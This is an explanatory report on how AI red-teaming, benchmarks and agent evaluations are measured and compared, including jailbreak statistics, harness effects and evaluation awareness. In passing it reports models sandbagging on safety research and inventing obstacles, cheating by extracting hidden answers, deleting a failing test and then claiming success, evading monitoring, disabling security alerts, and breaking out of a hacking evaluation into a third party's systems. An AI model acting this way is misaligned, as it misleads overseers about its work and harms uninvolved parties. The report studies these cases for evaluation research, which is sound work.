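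The Microsoft researchers then ran their own experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 49 responses under each of 49 settings. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% under almost all the settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries was much higher under some settings than others, because those settings gave many requests a small chance of success instead of concentrating the successes in a few. The choice of setting therefore mostly made little difference to the success rate for a single response, although Huang and colleagues had concluded that certain settings made the models more vulnerable.

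Another experiment tested whether elaborate attacks work better than repeating a plain request. In 2024, Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods, counting a request as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked. For their baseline, they sent each request once with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, also with no attack, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Even so, the 2024 comparison showed only that most of the methods beat a plain request sent once, not that they beat one sent repeatedly.

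Those 160 requests also illustrate a failure of measurement validity, because many were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy at the time. They found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category and concluded that OpenAI's models broke the company's own rules. Comparing categories is also risky, because the requests about hate speech may be harder to refuse than those about adult content.

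Grader error can create a difference between two equally safe models even when the grader is equally accurate on both. In the paper's example, both models comply with half of the requests and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the measured compliance rates are 60% and 46%. Changing the grader reversed the order of two Claude models in a published study: their success rates were 24% and 40% with one grader and 64% and 36% with another.

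Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an identical procedure, such as one a standards body might prescribe, is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing red-teaming results. If a developer trains its new model on the test requests, running the same test on the old and new versions is not a fair comparison. Conversely, an evaluator testing a system for Canada needs different requests in English and French, but can still compare the results if both tests use the same definition of harm.

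The paper's argument is strongest for comparisons between methods of attack, which make up most of its examples. It applies less to a single organisation that attacks several models with the same tools, number of tries and grader. The organisation still has to check the grader on each model, but grader error is unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 90%. The paper also exempts red teams that only look for examples of failures, because a developer can fix a reproducible failure without knowing how often it occurs.

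### What a clean result supports

If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts, as it is for a benchmark with no violations. This limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those 300, not to a method the team never tried.

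Kaur illustrates this with an extreme case. If a model failed only on one kind of request, which is very rare in the test but very common in use, it might pass a large test without any failures and still fail most of its users. To see how closely tests resemble use, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On average, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. However, most of those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not establish whether the tests resemble real attacks. Fixed attack sets in general overstate a model's protection against attackers who adapt, as Zou also argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

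### How rare a harm can red-teaming rule out?

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Either the model is dangerous and each trial produces harm with probability p, or it is acceptable and the probability is half that. If n independent trials produce no harm, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

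[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts from 2023, has 520 items. If p is 1%, a clean result on it multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by 0.07, so a person who began undecided should be about 93% confident that the model is acceptable. If p is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77 and confidence rises only to 56%. The table gives the number of harmless trials needed for stronger or weaker conclusions.

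| What the clean result achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is dangerous | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Would occur by luck less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Evaluators need about ten times as many trials for harms that are ten times as rare. If they can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds once p falls below roughly 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

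Comparing two models' failure rates takes more trials than bounding one model's failure rate. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. With 400 prompts per model, the chance is about 19%.

The mathematics is standard, as Kaur acknowledges. Kaur is right that a test with a few hundred prompts can establish something about common failures but almost nothing about very rare ones. But several of Kaur's more specific claims need qualifying.

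Kaur reviewed eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 items, and found them too small to rule out a rate of 0.1%. AILuminate's official English set, however, has 12,000 prompts, which would be enough if they were roughly independent.

The paper also claims that when failures are fairly common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a failure rate p of 1% and with 520 prompts, it is 1.4 times as strong. This is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate a single failure is also evidence of safety. A dangerous model should have failed about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so one failure is fewer than expected from either. By Kaur's formula, a single failure in 520 prompts counts against the model only if p is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean result only if p is below 0.13%. So p must fall in the narrow range between those values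 for a clean result to outweigh a failure that counts against the model. The paper mentions this change of direction in the body but not in the abstract.

In the 1% column, a model rated "acceptable" still produces harm in one trial in 200. Few people would accept that rate for instructions on making a nerve agent, so a regulator would have to choose a much lower p and run a much larger test.

Prompts from the same template are not independent, so Kaur suggests dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent prompts. That is fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a 1% rate, although Kaur counts AdvBench as large enough. These values of m and ρ are illustrative, but developers rarely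 publish the real ones.

### Counting campaigns instead of messages

The same formula works for testers who adapt, but the unit is a whole run of messages. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial, because the messages depend on one another. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different person, or with software that keeps nothing from the first run. Counting the messages as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Kaur considers this the most likely way to misuse the analysis in an evaluator's favour.

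A clean red-teaming campaign, in which the red team fails, is strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the same campaign would usually succeed against a dangerous model and usually fail against an acceptable one. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. An evaluator would need about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both, a clean result does not change the odds. To interpret a red team's failures, readers therefore need its success rate against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

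These percentages are invented, and the real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate the first, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the weakness. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The second is harder to estimate because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable, which is usually what the red-teaming was meant to find out.

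Repeated campaigns can also give false confidence. By Kaur's formula, five clean campaigns of the first kind cut the odds by a factor of about 59,000, but this assumes that each team has an independent 90% chance of finding the weakness. If all the teams learned from the same sources, they might find the same 90% of weaknesses and miss the same 10%, and the last four campaigns would add no information. A developer would then learn more from one team with a different background than from four more similar teams.

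Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the unit of a trial, the number of trials and successes, and the results from a positive control. A preliminary review of nine developers' documents found only one result with both an exact numerator and denominator. A reporting format, perhaps in the red-teaming standard ISO is drafting, could require those two numbers long before anyone agrees on which attacks to use.

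### Early attempts at a common yardstick

In 2024 several groups tried to make results comparable by standardising the list of harmful requests. HarmBench provided a shared framework for automated red-teaming, with 400 requests in the version Kaur analysed. It found that success rates fell when models wrote longer answers, so it held answer length constant. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect the grader was the real problem, since adding text to a harmful answer does not normally make it harmless. StrongREJECT, with 313 requests, addressed "empty jailbreaks", in which the model stops refusing but gives no useful help. JailbreakBench also asked evaluators to specify what access the attacker had to the model.

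These projects corrected real faults, but their lists of requests are too short to separate today's strongest models. A model that fails on 0.1% of requests would have a 73% chance of getting through all 313 in StrongREJECT without a failure. The requests are also public, so developers can train on them.

Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark that keeps about half of its 1,010 expert-written attacks private. The benchmark pairs every attack with a similar but harmless request and publishes two scores, one for harmful answers and one for unnecessary refusals.

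### Public rankings in 2026

Some evaluators now publish rankings of current models. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as successful only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 successful attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

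The size of the gap between Grok and Gemini depends on how the attacks were chosen. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random, and experts guided the other 500. The rates below count each successful attack once.

| Model | Random attacks | Expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% |

Grok was 3.5 times as vulnerable as Gemini to the random attacks but only 1.7 times as vulnerable to the expert-guided ones. The order is the same for both kinds of attack, and a buyer can rely on that order more than on either ratio.

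For the two models without a failure, the 1,000 random attacks suggest that at most about 0.3% of such attacks would work. The expert-guided attacks were not a random sample, so they do not lower this limit in any simple way. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls the result "not a certificate of safety". It estimates that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a successful attack on either model this way, compared with $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

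The $14,000 estimate is uncertain. If the unsuccessful search cost that much and discoveries occur at a steady average rate, the search would have had a 37% chance of finding nothing even if the true average cost per discovery were $14,000. The 95% lower limit on that average is about $4,700, which is still around 80 times the cost for Grok but only 17 times the cost for Gemini.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, covers many more models, with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan takes attacks from its public competitions, keeps the test items private and uses them to test new models as they come out. The attacks come from red-teaming, but the results can be compared because Gray Swan runs the attacks as a benchmark.

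The tracker's percentages do not all have the same denominator. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan publishes the chance that a model's safeguards fail in a single attempt. That chance was 5.7% for chemical misuse of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, Gray Swan counts failures within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these rates range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. For cheating on ordinary tasks, the figure is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

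The 5.7% and 2.3% results are less similar than they look, because a 5.7% chance of failure in one attempt would become 59% in 15 if attempts were independent. Under the same assumption, the Nvidia model's 94.3% failure rate within 15 attacks would correspond to about 17% per attack. Models can therefore be ranked within one of the tracker's tests, but percentages from different tests should not be compared directly.

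Even a ranking within one test may not hold for more persistent attackers. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that Cisco's tests ranked models differently for single prompts than for longer conversations. iAfrica reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, an effect that cannot be measured with a single attempt.

Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, it sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. None of this shows that the results are biased, but outsiders cannot check them by rerunning the tests, because the test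 items are private. Another organisation could check whether the models rank in the same order by testing the same versions with its own private attacks and the same number of attempts.

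## Can tests be standardised for models that act on their own and recognise tests?

Most of the tests described so far send a model a message and grade the reply. An agent may instead spend hours writing and running code, and its score depends on the tools, memory and instructions the evaluator gives it. Many models can also recognise a test, and some have done damage outside tests. A standard for agents has to account for all of this and still produce comparable results.

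### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

Agents' results vary so much from run to run partly because an early mistake can affect every later step. An agent that misreads a file in its third step may waste the next two hundred, while a chatbot that gives a bad answer to one of the 500 household questions can still answer the other 499 well. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluators introduce more sources of variance as they move from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several agents together.

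Long tasks are also expensive. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, a single test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings. Running a $26,000 test five times would cost $130,000, so evaluators are tempted to skip the repeats that would show how uncertain the result is.

Comparing an agent with people also requires paying people to attempt the same tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, paid about 500 members of the public $115 each for a 90-minute test session of about nine games. That was affordable because the games are short and need no expertise. If a programming task takes an expert 40 hours at $100 an hour, a single attempt costs $4,000, and having three experts attempt each of 50 such tasks would cost $600,000.

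Evaluators may not have enough time either. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with Astra before its release and reduced the scope of its assessment. The AEF-1 conditions for outside testing say that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### One model, two harnesses

On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

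| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. On the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between actions and uses compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

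The published pair of scores compares maximum effort on one harness with high effort on the other. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points, and the Provider Adapter run was always cheaper. The harness also affects what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning, because the choice of effort changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness and by about 3 on the Provider Adapter.

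OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

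Many reports of Astra's release compared its 99.9% with Sol's official score of 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers under the same simple conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends the second kind of test because it resembles the way customers use its products. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but its argument is sound for a buyer. A shared harness isn't entirely neutral either, because it disadvantages models trained to keep their reasoning. But ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so outsiders can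 check less of what happened.

The choice of harness should depend on the purpose of the test. A ranking of models needs a common harness, while a buyer needs results from the harness that comes with the product. A test for dangerous capabilities needs the strongest harness that an attacker could plausibly use, because an evaluator who used only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated Astra.

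A test method for agents would have to specify:

- the version of the harness, the exact instructions and the tools;
- what the model may remember, and what happens when its history gets too long;
- the reasoning effort, and the limits on time, tokens and money;
- the number of attempts, and whether the evaluator may pick the best setting after seeing the results;
- what counts as cheating, and how it affects the score.

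A standard that required "human-level" results would also have to specify which measure of human performance it uses. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. Both figures can be right, because a person who finishes a game but takes too many actions loses points.

A fixed harness also becomes outdated as developers find better ways to manage memory. The owner of the standard could keep one harness unchanged for comparisons and let evaluators report a second result using the best harness they can build. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now does something similar, with separate labels for the two harnesses.

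### Low scores and weak effort

Sol's first score on ARC-AGI-3 was low partly because of poor elicitation. The harness made the model forget what it had learned. OpenAI noticed the problem because the low score made its product look bad and gave it a reason to investigate. A developer has much less reason to look for mistakes when a model scores poorly on a test of hacking or biological weapons, since a higher score could bring restrictions or delay a release. Elicitation therefore needs more outside scrutiny on dangerous-capability tests than on tests that developers use in their advertising.

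The model itself can also cause a low score. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* calls strategic underperformance on a capability test "sandbagging". OpenAI has reported a case that looks similar but may have a different explanation. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. They then gave it matched programming tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the first group and 16% in the second.

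Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that Astra did this strategically. He suggested that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation. Whatever the motive, an evaluator who used only the safety version would have measured less than two thirds of what the model achieved on matched tasks. In most sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

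Nobody can prove that elicitation is complete, so a standard cannot sensibly require it. It could instead require evaluators to try several framings of the same task and report how many hours they spent, which settings they tried and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If the score was still rising, readers should treat the result as a lower limit on the model's ability.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

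METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures an agent's "time horizon" on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can run.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three incompatible estimates. The model often cheated, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness.

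| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | far outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but did not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

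Each rule has a different bias. If evaluators count cheating as failure, a model that could have solved the task honestly gets no credit for that ability. If they count it as success, they credit the model with programming it did not do, although finding the fault may itself show skill at hacking. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A standard should require results under all three rules, and readers should distrust a time horizon when those results differ this much.

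How much a model cheats may also depend on the harness. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence cheating. A laboratory that states the rules more clearly might measure a different time horizon for the same model.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR's own measurement could not have supported it.

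### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and count how often it mentions a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a grader scores these remarks on a scale from hedged comments such as "this might be a test" to confident statements. The percentage of responses counted as test-aware depends on where researchers set the threshold. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used this kind of measurement and reported that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Such a rise may mean that a model recognises more tests, or only that it mentions them more often.

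Reading a model's reasoning also misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore treats written remarks as a lower limit on how often models recognise tests. It cites a finding that models without a reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time, although they do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of them.

Researchers can instead show a model a record of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. One earlier study did this with nine leading models and 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The method measures whether a model can tell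 the difference when asked, so it gives little evidence of how often the model thinks about it unprompted.

A third approach is to examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while it processes text. Researchers fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that predicts from these numbers whether a prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that such probes could separate test prompts from other prompts in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. At a score of 0.7, a probe gets three comparisons in ten wrong. A probe may also pick up differences in style between the two sets of prompts that don't affect the model's behaviour.

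Anthropic tries to measure whether a model's internal recognition of a test affects its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each record from a simulated audit, and a grader scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic does not estimate whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This gap is serious because readers cannot correct the audit's results without knowing the direction of the error.

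Evaluation awareness has also risen in Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that these models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models at OpenAI behaved worse in tests than in real use. They tested whether six models respected warnings that appeared during a task, and compared the results with similar situations in records of real programming work. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

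Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in test cases than in real ones, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones. A model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more than its awareness of being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick and ignored it.

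Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success rate. Telling them the evaluation's correct purpose raised it substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than the first comparison, in which the models that guessed correctly may have differed in other ways. The match between test cases and real ones was also only approximate.

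OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test may therefore be good enough to rank models, but it would be a poor basis for a pass mark. Adding a fixed number of points would not correct the scores, because the gap for one model was nearly four times the gap for another.

A small experiment on two Anthropic models suggests that awareness of being tested can also improve behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

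This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's experiment, because the added line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is close to stating its purpose. The researcher calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of the researcher's other honeypots, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws that nobody had planted as a trap. A standard that relied on obvious honeypots could therefore make such a model look better behaved than it is.

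Other researchers have found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one 2026 study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another that found recognising a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities. A high rate of test awareness is therefore a reason to investigate a result, but evaluators can't tell from the rate how to adjust the result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness has already influenced some alignment evaluations. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of such awareness.

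### More realistic tests and their limits

If models recognise tests by their artificial details, evaluators can try to remove those details. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying information and has a new model continue them. For agents, a second model simulates the tools' replies. But these replies may contain inconsistencies, which more capable models are better at noticing. OpenAI warns that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

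Removing written signs of test awareness can also hide the problem. The researcher Ivanov examined changes meant to make tests more realistic in Petri, a tool for automated audits. The changes were effective at reducing written remarks about being tested. But when he asked models to classify the resulting records, they still recognised them as tests. A standard that measured realism only by reading the chain of thought would have counted the changes as a success.

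Realism also makes a test harder to standardise. Fixed tasks allow comparisons over several years, but newer models are more likely to recognise them. If the test's owner replaces the tasks for each generation, nobody can tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the test, unless the owner runs both versions for a while, as IIHS did with its side-impact tests.

Evaluators can avoid artificial tasks by studying real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) analysed 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Some sessions may be counted in both figures. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Real use can also reveal failures that test writers might not think of. At OpenAI,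 a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them.

Such records come too late to help decide whether to release a model to the public, although a developer can collect some from its own staff first. They are also hard to compare, because users and tasks change, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and a developer's researchers use a model differently from its customers. OpenAI also uses auditing agents, a form of automated red-teaming, to search for rare failures by changing tasks and adapting to the model's responses. The results are hard to compare for the same reasons.

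Studying a model's internal representations could show how it would behave if it did not believe it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. The researchers knew what to look for because they had created the behaviour. In an ordinary model they would not know the right answer in advance, and an adjustment that reduced the model's awareness of being tested might also change other behaviour.

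The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside laboratories usually lack. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside organisations work inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals. METR considers deep access essential. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught them to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary test before release cannot show whether such models have improved or have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

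Until internal methods are more reliable, a standard could require developers to publish the gap between test results and behaviour in comparable real situations. OpenAI has begun to track this gap. Publishing it would show buyers and regulators how misleading test scores can be, though models could still recognise tests.

### When the test itself is dangerous

OpenAI and METR reported in August 2026 that, the month before, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Until then, badly designed tests had mainly produced wrong scores, but this one harmed an organisation that had no part in it.

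In response, OpenAI built a test to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. That is a large improvement if both models ran under the same conditions. But even 100 runs in which a model never exceeded its target would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, and a model that recognised the test might behave differently elsewhere.

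Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published guidance on such incidents on 16 October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. An outsider tricking an agent into misbehaving does not in itself count as a control incident.

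The guidance contains ten voluntary practices. The table combines the agencies' text with the summaries in the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Practice | What the agencies ask of evaluators |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, state the limits of the task, and be able to stop them quickly |
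| 2. Readiness of staff | Hold drills, involve outside auditors, and start only when senior leaders accept the risk |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, harness, computers and network for unexpected activity |
| 4. Reliable monitors | Red-team the monitors and keep agents from interfering with them |
| 5. Evidence | Preserve the model, the test environment and logs that allow a full reconstruction |
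| 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials they accessed |
| 7. Recovery | Verify before restarting that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts |
| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses |
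| 10. Public information | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the security around them. Operators should therefore test their controls before relying on them. They may use AI systems to run these tests only where actions outside the task could not harm critical systems.

This is a management process, so a laboratory can follow it without producing comparable scores. The agencies also leave a common scale for incident severity to future work. The logs could still improve measurement, because a second evaluator could use them to check for cheating and recalculate the score under a different rule.

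In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed. Parnes founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The eighth practice does ask operators to notify victims, but it is voluntary, so an organisation attacked by an agent still depends on the operator's cooperation unless a law requires disclosure.

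Safer tests may also be less realistic. An agent with a restricted network and no access to ordinary services may fail at a task it could complete elsewhere, and the restrictions may help it recognise the test. A standard for hacking evaluations would therefore have to specify the containment as well as the harness. Otherwise, two laboratories could get different scores from the same model because one restricted it more tightly.

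## How can the help that AI gives to human users be measured?

A model can score well on a chemistry or biology benchmark and still provide little uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using it. Experts usually write or choose the questions, as they did for DualChem, but a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. A beginner may also lack the hands-on practice that laboratory work requires.

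*NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that, according to NIST's draft guidance, automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, stable and easy to verify, and less well when a person is part of the process.

Having experts judge a model's answers doesn't show how much the model helped, either. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four popular chatbots. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that each one produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours, after the tester got round its refusals, and that experts judged the plans viable. That is good evidence that the safeguards failed. But the tests can't show how much the chatbots added, because GAO didn't compare them with people planning with an ordinary web search.

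### How an uplift study works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chat assistant helps beginners to repair oil lamps. They recruit 200 people who have never repaired one. They assign 100 at random to use the assistant and the web, and the other 100, the control group, to use only the web. If people chose for themselves, the keener ones might pick the assistant and do better because they were keener. Everyone gets an identical broken lamp and the same amount of time. An examiner who does not know who had the assistant then checks whether each lamp burns safely.

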